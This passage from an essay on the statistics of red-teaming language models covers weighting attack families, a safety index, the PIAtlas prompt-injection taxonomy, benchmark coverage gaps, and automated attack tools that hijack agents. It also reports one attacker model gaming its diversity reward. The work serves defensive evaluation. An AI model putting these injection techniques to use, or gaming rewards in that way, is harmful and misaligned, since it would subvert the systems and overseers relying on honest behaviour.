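The worst-family rate also depends on how attacks are divided into families, though in a different way from the equally weighted average. Suppose that C's rate of 0.40 for Model 1 is an average over three languages with rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80. If the tester lists the languages separately, the worst-family rate doubles to 0.80, revealing a real weakness that the average over C concealed.

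Dividing attacks into more families also leaves fewer attempts for each one, so chance inflates the highest measured rate more. If 20 families all have a true rate of 10% and the tester makes 50 attempts with each, the highest measured rate will be about 18% on average. The tester can reduce this error by retesting the family that had the highest rate with new attempts and reporting the second result.

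The worst-family rate also depends on only one family. If Model 1's developer eliminated all failures against A and B, the rate would still be 0.40, even though an operator facing the logged mix of attacks would see about two thirds fewer successful attacks. The worst family may also be one that few attackers can use, because it takes rare skills or a lot of money.

Some testers therefore measure the attacker's cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This ranking needs no weights either, since an attacker can choose the cheapest method. But it depends on the testers' skill, because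 a more capable team might find a cheaper method.

The simplest safeguard against a bad choice of weights is to publish the rate for every family. Readers can then apply weights that suit their situation or look for the worst family. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 models, suggests that companies do this at every model release and hold back a deployment if results get worse for any of the top three attack procedures or types of content. The deployment rule is a kind of weighting, since worse results for the fourth procedure would not trigger it.

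### Families that the test leaves out

A test can include only the families that its designer has thought of and can afford to run. Let F be the set of all families and S the set that the tester actually tries. Then

highest p(a) among families in S ≤ highest p(a) among families in F.

The two sides are equal only if S includes a family with the highest rate. Damianakis and Psounis state the same relation in terms of the survival rate, which is the share of cases in which the target withstands the attack. The lowest survival rate among the tested classes cannot be below the lowest among all classes.

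If the tester in the example leaves out C, the worst-family rate falls to 0.10 for Model 1 and 0.08 for Model 2. With C included, the rates are four and three times as high, respectively. Leaving out families can lower the true worst-family rate but never raise it. A measured rate can still be too high because of chance or a judge that counts harmless replies as successes.

Omitting a family can raise or lower the average. Without C, the equally weighted averages are both 0.055, and the two models appear equally safe. Without A, they are 0.25 and 0.165, both higher than with all three families. A reader who knows only that a test omitted some families can tell that the worst rate is at least as high as the worst one tested, but not whether the average is too high or too low. Coverage studies try to measure how many known techniques a test has missed.

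An adaptive attacker, which can try anything and keep what works, may not solve this problem. In principle, it can do at least as well as an attacker restricted to a single family, but with a limited number of attempts it may do worse.

Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in which Gemini 3.8 Flash was attacked while working with software tools. A general adaptive attacker succeeded within 150 attempts in 40% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, it succeeded in 64% of the same scenarios.

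Damianakis and Psounis infer that a general search does not fully explore an individual technique. To see how this can happen, suppose that in some scenario one family succeeds on 1% of attempts and five others never succeed. An attacker that uses all 150 attempts on the effective family has a 78% chance of at least one success. An attacker that divides them equally among the six families tries the effective one only 25 times, so its chance is 22%. A good adaptive attacker should notice which family is working and concentrate on it, but when successes are this rare, it may have none to learn from until it has used most of its attempts.

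So the 40% for the general attacker was neither the worst-family rate nor an upper limit on it. A tester who wants the worst-family rate has to test each important attack family separately, with a full attempt budget for each. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting results for each class alongside the overall rate of an adaptive attacker, so that readers can see which techniques a claim of robustness depends on.

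### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Many readers will encounter these choices only through a single score that combines them. *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced one such score, the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

The index has five component tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. Four come from public evaluations, and the company developed the last itself to test whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques.

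Other components of the index can also include attacks. Scale Labs, which developed FORTRESS, says the original version pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a related subject. A reader who knew only the weight of AA-Safety-Adversarial therefore couldn't tell how much of the index depends on resistance to attack.

Artificial Analysis chose the harms in its index by severity and expert judgement. The index covers harms that are "near universally condemned", have no legitimate use, and were considered most worrying by the company's industry partners. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. In effect, these subjects have a weight of zero. This is a sensible way to begin, because people can agree on what counts as a failure for the harms included, but a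 high score is not evidence that a model protects private data.

The score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. If the score left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

A reader cannot work out a model's failure rate from the weighted score alone. Suppose, with invented weights, that the score is an average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90. So does a model that refuses 85% and answers 100%, although harmful requests succeed three times as often against it. If refusals counted four times as much as answers, the first model would score higher, at 92 to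 88. If both counted equally, the second would score higher, at 92.5 to 87.5.

A weakness against a single attack family can also barely lower the score. If one family accounts for a tenth of the harmful requests, a model that falls for it every time loses at most ten percentage points from its refusal rate. The combined score falls by even less, because the refusal rate is only part of it. A buyer who expects attackers to exploit the weakest point needs separate results for each attack family.

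Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models as complete services, using their developers' own services with whatever safeguards those include. It runs models with downloadable weights on its own computers without any separate safety filters, so those tests target only the model.

The company does this to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model. Somebody who downloads a model can run it without filters, so testing it with filters would overstate the protection against that person. Some legitimate users also depend on the model's own refusals. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open model on an isolated network, out of reach of any filter a developer operates online.

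But the index does not estimate the failure rate of an open model that a bank runs behind its own filters. A gap between an open and a proprietary model also does not show that the proprietary developer trained its model better, since some of the difference may come from filters. Even for the motivated attacker, the comparison may understate the risk from open models, because someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, which is a stronger attack than sending it requests.

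The index can support a claim that one model, as Artificial Analysis ran it, balanced refusing and answering these requests better than another, given the company's weights. It can also help a buyer shortlist models. It cannot give the chance that a real attack will succeed, because the requests are not a sample from a population of real attacks. A model's rank also does not show how it would do against its worst attack family.

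Developers have also begun to train models against the same kinds of risk. In its post, Scale AI describes training NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to be safer in four risk areas from a classification that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October. All three companies are partners in the risk taxonomy that Artificial Analysis launched with its index. Training on a category of risk is legitimate and differs from training on the test questions. But if developers concentrate on the categories the index counts, scores will probably improve faster than safety in the areas it leaves out.

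## Listing attack families and estimating what was missed

Survey statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the sampling frame. If a pollster draws numbers from a telephone directory, people without a listed number can't be selected, however many calls the pollster makes. In a red-teaming test, the frame is the list of attack families, and a family missing from it gets no weight.

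Unlike pollsters, who can compare a directory with a census, testers have no complete list of attacks to check theirs against, because somebody can always invent a new attack. They can still choose a good list, and can sometimes estimate how much it leaves out.

### What makes a list usable

Suppose the museum's tester lists four families: messages in French, false claims to be staff, requests for the prize code, and messages written by a search program. The list mixes an attack's language, the reason it gives, its goal and how the attacker found it, so one message can belong to all four families. For example, a search program could write a French message in which someone posing as a curator asks for the prize code. When families overlap like this, their shares of attempts add up to more than 1, and nobody can say which family should get credit for a success.

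Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy both to write attacks with their tool AutoPI and to measure its coverage. They require that the taxonomy's classes not overlap and that it divide attacks only by technique, so that a new goal or a new way of delivering an attack doesn't count as a new technique. Each class must also be concrete enough for a language model to write an attack from its description, which rules out a family such as "clever manipulation".

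They use PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection that came out in October 2026. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text. They imagine an attacker whose goal is fixed, and consider which other parts of the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. They find six, and each becomes a class:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
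|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | 3 | 18 |

The table shows the version that AutoPI used. It has 132 sub-techniques, one more than the published version, because AutoPI's developers added an entry for a technique that had none. Written rules settle the borderline cases. For example, claiming authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, but imitating the formatting of a trusted source counts as structural spoofing.

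Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as an approximation. They tested them against the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classifications. Of those categories, 779 fitted at least one class and the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is good evidence that the list covers the attacks researchers had already described, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has described. The taxonomy would also be slow to add a class for such attacks, because its rules require a new class to have appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents.

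Classifying attacks by a single principle also leaves things out. PIAtlas ignores how an attack reaches the model, yet it classifies 13 publicly disclosed incidents and finds that many depended mainly on delivery, such as hiding text from human reviewers. A tester therefore needs separate lists of delivery routes and goals to combine with the list of attack families.

### Which families common benchmarks contain

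A shared list lets researchers check what existing tests leave out. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks, and required it to quote the words that justified each label. On a sample of 300 records, its labels agreed closely with a human's, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That person had helped write the taxonomy, so the check doesn't show whether an outsider would apply the classes the same way.

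Researchers often use four of these benchmarks to evaluate defences for AI agents. The table gives the percentage of templates in each that contain each class:

| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
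| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The audit counts a class as present if at least 5% of the templates contain it. By this rule, ASB and InjecAgent cover two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. A defence could therefore score well on all four benchmarks and still fail against every attack based on scenario framing.

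Even "four of six" is generous, because obfuscation counts as present in AgentDyn with only one template out of 11 and in AgentDojo with only three out of 36. A percentage rule is also stricter for large benchmarks than for small ones. A benchmark of ASB's size could include 99 templates from a class and still not be counted as covering it. Publishing the number of templates in each class would avoid both problems.

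Adding more templates of the same kinds would not close these gaps. ASB has more than 50 times as many templates as AgentDojo but covers half as many classes. Two sources in the audit contain injections from all six classes, but they have only 154 and 20 templates.

### Why search programs repeat themselves

The list is still needed when a search program generates the attacks. Such a program can find attacks that no person thought of, but many end up repeating a few attacks, as the question-writing model trained by Perez and colleagues did.

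The usual training method explains why. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes it for two recent attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The attacker model writes a group of attacks with the same goal. Each attack scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, whether the trick it uses is old or new. Training then makes the attacks that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose the museum's attacker model has one approach that works 60% of the time and another that works 10% of the time but has hardly been tried. Training moves attempts from the second to the first because that raises the average score. The second approach may disappear before the model has had enough practice to improve it.

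Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described the same trade-off in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning produced successful but nearly identical attacks, while prompting a model for attacks produced varied ones that rarely worked. To address this, they first had a language model generate many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker model then made several attempts in a row, could see its earlier ones, and was rewarded for attacks that both worked and differed from those attempts in style or tactics.

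This remedy depends on how the program measures difference. The simplest measures compare wording, by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. But a message from someone posing as a curator and one from someone posing as an electrician might share hardly any words, even though both falsely claim to come from staff.

An attacker model can learn to exploit a diversity reward. He and colleagues report that RL-Hammer's developers found their model earning this reward by changing capitalization and wording or adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith instead rewards randomness in word choice and reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed. OpenAI's more recent GPT-Red also narrowed to a few strategies when it trained against a single defender.

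Labelling attacks by technique is harder to exploit, since changing an attack's capitalization doesn't change its technique. But the tester still needs a list of techniques to choose labels from.

### Success rate and variety

Two studies measured how far success and variety can diverge. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for ways to attack AI agents through the emails, calendars and other content they read. The researchers count a vulnerability as unique if it has a new combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place where the attacker plants the text. One component of the program, Explore, proposes tests of combinations that the program has not yet confirmed. The other, Exploit, repeats and extends what has worked.

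They ran the program on AgentDojo with each component alone and with both:

| Components | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Someone who looked only at the success rate would choose Exploit over Explore and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities. Part of that gap comes from the design, because Exploit on its own could work only with candidates from an initial survey of the agent. In the last row, the two components together did better on both measures, so success and variety don't always conflict.

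The two measures can also rank defences differently. PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, and that neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

AutoPI varies its attacks by working through the taxonomy. For each scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, it first tries a standard attack. If that fails, it writes one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques and reworks each failure up to three times, stopping at the first success or after 529 attempts in total. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three other adaptive tools on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. A language model, given only the text of each successful attack,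 then labelled the techniques in it.

AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques (91%). PIMiner had the next-widest coverage, with 22 (65%). Climbing the Hill, which uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI with the same amount of compute. But even in a longer run, its successful attacks covered only 21 techniques, and over 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority.

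Tools differ in their attacker models and training, so the most informative comparison is between two ways of running AutoPI. Both had a budget of 529 attempts. Reworking one strong standard attack broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, all of which appeared in the first 100 attempts. Going through the taxonomy broke 42.9% of scenarios and covered 31 techniques, with new ones still appearing after attempt 100.

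AutoPI has an obvious advantage because its developers scored it with the same taxonomy it used to write its attacks. When they compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. They also used two embedding models, instead of the taxonomy, to measure how much the attack texts differed. On all scenarios, the two tools were about equal by one model, and PIMiner was ahead by the other. On the scenarios that AgentDojo's standard attack did not break, AutoPI was ahead by both. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied than PIMiner's, but by less than the counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest.

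### Whether variety produces a better defence

Developers also use successful attacks as training data to teach a model to resist them. If variety matters, a smaller but more varied collection could be more useful than a larger one.

The PIPETTE study (He et al.) tested this by running PISmith and RL-Hammer against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The study then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. It reported the most successful attack on each copy, which hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of the 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11.

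Forty tasks are too few to settle much. If the two copies had faced separate random samples of 40, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points, which just includes zero. But both copies faced the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks the groups of 19 and 11 share. If all 11 were among the 19, the copies' results differed on eight tasks, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If no task was in both groups, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The totals alone do not show which case is closer to the truth.

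The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates examples of correct behaviour:

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
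| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but the difference is only one or two tasks in every row except the first. Retraining the same model might change the count by that much.

The 40 tasks are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, therefore treats the results as a stress test on known weak spots. The 47.5% figure does not estimate the share of all AgentDojo tasks on which the model is vulnerable.

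PIPETTE's own attack tool, which rewards successes that use a new strategy, provides some further evidence that variety explains the gap. It collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools, and the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on them by reinforcement learning was hijacked on only eight of the 40 tasks. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. But the tools also differ in how they sample tasks and how many attacks they collected, and He and colleagues do not claim that low variety fully explains the gap. The study shows that 7,132 successes need not be better training data than 4,282, but not how much a given increase in variety improves a defence.

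### Estimating the share still unseen

After a test, the tester has a list of techniques that worked and wants to know how many successes would come from techniques not yet on the list. The Good–Turing method estimates this without a complete taxonomy. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it for codebreaking during the Second World War.

Suppose the museum's tester has collected 200 successful attacks and labelled the technique in each. Some techniques appear dozens of times, and six appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success uses an unseen technique is

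number of techniques seen exactly once / number of successes = 6/200 = 3%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 200 successes at random. Its technique is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the six that appeared once, which has a chance of 6/200. The success we set aside stands in for the tester's next success.

The 3% is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. If 8% of attempts succeed, about 0.24% of all attempts would succeed through an unseen technique.

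The estimate is rough because only six techniques appeared exactly once. If four others appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 7%. If no technique appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 0%, which is no more believable than the zero-width interval after a test without successes.

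A share of 3% could belong to one missing technique or to 30 very rare ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they estimate the minimum number missing with a formula called Chao1. It divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 6²/(2 × 4), which gives an estimated minimum of between four and five missing techniques.

Whoever labels the attacks must be able to add new techniques. If they have to assign every attack to one of PIAtlas's 34 techniques, they will put a new kind of attack under the nearest existing label, and the estimate cannot include it.

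### Why search breaks the estimate

Like the rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging population, so it fails for programs that adapt their search.

Suppose a program's first 50 successes include six techniques that each appear once, so the estimate is 6/50, or 12%. False claims to be staff turn out to work best, and the program's next 150 successes all use them. The same six techniques still appear once each, so the estimate falls to 6/200, or 3%, even though the tester has learned nothing more about the missing techniques.

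A program rewarded for novelty has the opposite problem. If it never repeated a technique, every technique it used would appear once and the estimate would be 100%, however few techniques were left to find.

Fuzzing researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate residual risk, which is the chance that, after a campaign has found no bugs, the next generated input will expose one. A first bug would be a new behaviour of the program, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper limit on the residual risk. A Good–Turing estimator can estimate that chance if the fuzzer draws its inputs at random. But many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and build later inputs from them. A behaviour that was almost impossible to reach at the start can become easy to reach an hour later, so an estimate based on its rarity so far understates the remaining risk, a problem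 that *STADS* describes as adaptive sampling bias.

The estimate can also be accurate for one attacker and badly wrong for another. Climbing the Hill had 788 labelled successes on AgentDojo, covering 21 techniques. At least two of those techniques appeared in most of its successes, so at most 19 can have appeared only once, and its Good–Turing estimate is at most 19/788, or about 2.4%. That may be a fair prediction for Climbing the Hill's own next success, but AutoPI succeeded against the same target with at least ten techniques that Climbing the Hill's successes never used.

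A tester can avoid the problem of adaptation by separating search from estimation. After the search, the tester stops updating the attacker model, draws new goals at random, and collects new successes for the estimate. Alternatively, the tester can again treat each complete search as a single trial and record the first technique that succeeds in each.

AutoPI's results nearly fit the second design, since it searches each scenario separately and stops at the first success. But it always tries the techniques in the same order, with most kinds of obfuscation near the end. A late technique is tried only in scenarios where all the earlier ones failed, so it will look rarer than it is.

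### Coverage depends on the taxonomy

When no random sample is available, the tester can fall back on coverage, the share of listed techniques with at least one success. Like an equally weighted average, coverage depends on how the list divides attacks. The same successful attacks give very different figures at the three levels of PIAtlas:

| Tool | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
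| AutoPI | 100% | 91% | 59% |
| PIMiner | 100% | 65% | 36% |
| Climbing the Hill | 100% | 62% | 29% |

Measured by class, the three tools are equally thorough. AutoPI's 91% coverage would also fall to 70% if researchers added ten techniques to the list that AutoPI had not used. None of these figures can be compared with coverage of a different taxonomy, or of ASPIRE's combinations of consequence, method and place. Using one fixed version of the list and reporting coverage at every level solves part of the problem, but techniques missing from the list are still left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

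The divisions in PIAtlas reflect some real differences between attacks. Damianakis and Psounis used a program to group the 4,663 templates by similarity, without using their labels. When they instructed the embedding model to represent how an attack was constructed, agreement between the groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. But templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even when they used identical techniques, which means that much of the similarity was in each benchmark's wording.

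Low coverage is also hard to interpret. AutoPI covered only nine of the 34 techniques against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the study. The target may resist the other 25, or the attacker model may have been too weak to make them work. Publishing the number of serious attempts with each technique would help distinguish these explanations, because 500 failed attempts are better evidence of resistance than five.

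### One success per technique

A technique that worked once adds as much to coverage as one that worked 500 times. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each cover 100% of the classes only because each had one success that used scenario framing. AutoPI had 16 such successes, spread over all four scenario-framing techniques. A developer deciding what to fix first needs these counts and each family's success rate at least as much as the coverage.

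A single success can also be a mistake by the judge. The museum's judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If the tester tries a technique 60 times and it never works, there is a 95% chance that the judge records at least one success. With enough attempts, coverage would approach 100% even against a chatbot that never leaks. AutoPI's main experiment largely avoids this because a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. With a less reliable judge, the tester could require a second success on a new attempt or have a person read the single flagged reply.

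### Attacks that combine techniques

Real attacks rarely consist of a single technique. In the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median attack combined three techniques from two classes. They see no conflict with the requirement that classes must not overlap, because they label individual pieces of text: each piece has one place in the taxonomy, but an attack can contain several pieces. (The one exception is obfuscation, which can share a piece of text with another class.)

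Combining techniques in one attack complicates the measurement of coverage, because a successful attack is counted as covering every technique in it, including any that had no effect. On a smaller benchmark, eight successes from PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques, compared with 8.8 for AutoPI. Most of the difference came from the number of techniques in each attack, which averaged 5.2 for PIMiner and 1.6 for AutoPI. To find out which techniques mattered, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and retry the attack.

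A combination may also work when none of its parts works alone. AutoPI specifies only one sub-technique at a time, so it could miss such attacks. Testing every combination is impractical because the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three. AutoPI's 529 attempts per scenario would cover only about 6% of the pairs.

The six classes, however, form only 15 pairs, few enough to test each one. A tester who needs weights that add up to 1 can treat each common combination as a separate family. For the museum, the three families would be English messages that falsely claim to come from staff, foreign-language messages that make the same claim, and foreign-language messages that don't. Each of these attacks then belongs to exactly one family, and the tester can see whether the combination succeeds more often than either part alone.

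## Dividing attempts among families and computing the uncertainty

So far, a family's weight has also been its share of the attempts, but the two can differ. If real attackers use family A 90% of the time, A should count for 90% of the average, but it doesn't have to make up 90% of the attempts. The tester can measure each family separately and apply the weights afterwards. Some ways of dividing the attempts give a much more precise average than others.

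### Stratified sampling

Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. The tester decides in advance to make n_h attempts with each family h, measures the family's success rate p_h, and adds up w_h p_h over the families. If the attempts are independent, the variance of the result is

Σ w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

One more attempt with family h lowers this variance by about w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h². If that gain is larger for one family than for another, moving an attempt to it makes the estimate more precise. The best division therefore makes the gain equal for every family, which happens when

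n_h ∝ w_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This rule is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives more attempts to families that count for more in the average and to families whose results vary more, meaning those with success rates nearer 50%.

In the earlier three-family example, Model 1 fails 1%, 10% and 40% of the time against families A, B and C, and the attack logs give the families weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, so the true average is 0.025. The possible divisions of 1,000 attempts compare as follows, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate.

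| Division of 1,000 attempts | A | B | C | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family drawn at random each time | about 900 | about 80 | about 20 | 0.0049 |
| Proportional to weight | 900 | 80 | 20 | 0.0046 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.0051 |
| Neyman | 726 | 195 | 79 | 0.0039 |

A proportional division would need about 1,370 attempts to match the precision of Neyman allocation, and an equal division about 1,710.

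The formula uses the success rates that the test is supposed to find, so the tester has to guess them or run a small pilot first. Using the pilot rates directly is risky because 50 attempts with A have a 61% chance of producing no successes. The formula would then give A no further attempts, even though it has 90% of the weight. A common precaution is to add one success and one failure to each family's pilot results, which turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52. If the pilot rates for B and C were accurate, the division would become about 785, 153 and 62, and the standard error would still round to 0.0039, so a rough guess is good enough as long as it isn't zero.

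Even the best division may not be enough to compare two models. Model 2's average under the same weights is 0.038, which is 1.3 percentage points higher. With 1,000 attempts on each model, divided in the best way for each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 2.7 points. Sending the same attacks to both models and analysing the differences attack by attack usually helps, because an attack that is strong against one model is often strong against the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such pairing made comparisons several times more powerful.

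### A different division for the worst family

Neyman allocation is a poor choice for estimating the worst-family rate. It assigns 79 attempts to C, so the 95% interval for C's rate of 40% runs from about 29% to 51%. Proportional allocation assigns C 20 attempts, and the interval runs from about 19% to 61%. Both rules assign C few attempts because it has little weight in the average, but a family's weight doesn't affect whether it is the worst.

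An equal division narrows the interval to between 35% and 45%. The tester can narrow it slightly more by working in two stages, first making 100 attempts for each family and then 700 new ones for the family with the highest observed rate. If that family is C, as it almost certainly would be here, the second stage alone gives an interval from 36% to 44%. A tester who wants to estimate both the average and the worst-family rate has to compromise, for example by setting a minimum number of attempts for every family and dividing the rest by Neyman's rule.

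In the 1980s and 1990s, software engineers debated a similar choice between partition testing, which divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tries some from each, and random testing, which draws inputs from the whole range. Duran and Ntafos reported in 1984 that random testing did nearly as well as partition testing in their simulations, although many engineers had assumed that careful partitioning was far better. Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing could do better or worse than random testing, depending on how the inputs that cause failures were spread across the groups. Chen and Yu later proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if each group gets tests in proportion to its size.

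Dividing attempts equally among the three families works better when the failures are in families that attackers rarely use. With 100 attempts on Model 1, random draws from the logged mix have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure, and a proportional division has a 94% chance. An equal division is almost certain to find one, because it makes 33 attempts with C. But if only A worked, still at 1%, the equal division would have a 28% chance and the other two about 60%.

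### Repeated tries and reworded attacks

The formulas above assume that attempts are independent. Suppose the museum's tester has 50 messages and sends each one 20 times. If a message worked the first time, it will probably work again, so the later tries add less information than new messages would.

Statisticians measure this similarity by the intraclass correlation ρ. Here, ρ is the variance of the messages' success probabilities divided by R(1 − R), where R is the average success rate. It is 0 if every message has the same chance of working and 1 if each message either always works or never does. With m tries per message, the variance of the estimated average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

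1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. If R is 8% and ρ is 0.3, the tester's options with 1,000 attempts are:

| Design | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, once each | 1 | 1,000 | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| 100 messages, 10 times each | 3.7 | 270 | 4.8% to 11.2% |
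| 50 messages, 20 times each | 6.7 | 149 | 3.6% to 12.4% |

More repetition hardly helps. However often the tester resends the 50 messages, the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

The same applies to 20 rewordings of one message, or to many attacks on one goal. One remedy is to treat each group as a unit when calculating the interval. A cluster bootstrap does this by drawing whole groups at random from the results, with replacement, recalculating the average, and repeating the process thousands of times to see how much the average varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions in this way. The method needs a fair number of groups, so it would give little information about a test with only the museum's two goals.

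Ignoring the groups can make standard errors far too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also counted variation from the choice of judge and prompt wording. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in his safety and ideology examples.

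Messing also tested how best to allocate a fixed number of model calls on a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used a pilot to choose between new questions, new wordings and repeats. That plan added new questions first and used new wordings only when the questions ran out.

Repeats are useful when the tester wants to know about individual attacks. Freenor and colleagues sent each of their 384 attacks 50 times (19,200 exchanges) to find pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. They showed these pairs to a language model, which used the contrast to write better instructions for the attack generator. Pairs chosen after a single try of each attack produced a smaller improvement, because a weak attack sometimes works once and a strong one sometimes fails.

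Even with 50 tries, the estimate for a single attack has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Most of the repeats would have added little precision to the average over all attacks. If ρ were 0.3 there too, the 19,200 exchanges would estimate that average about as precisely as 1,220 independent ones.

### Random seeds

All the attempts in one run of a search program also form a group, because early luck affects everything the program tries later. The random seed, a number that sets the program's random choices, can therefore change the result of the whole run.

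Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini with Go-Explore, a program that records the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They compared two ways of deciding whether two situations were the same, one based only on the tools the model had used and the other also on the user's messages. They ran each version with the same five seeds and counted the alerts from an automatic detector.

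The counts ranged from 0 to 16. The simpler version averaged 1.8 alerts with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the more detailed version averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0. The paper calls this an eightfold spread, although the highest count was only about 3.5 times the more detailed version's average. A ratio also describes this range poorly because the lowest count was zero.

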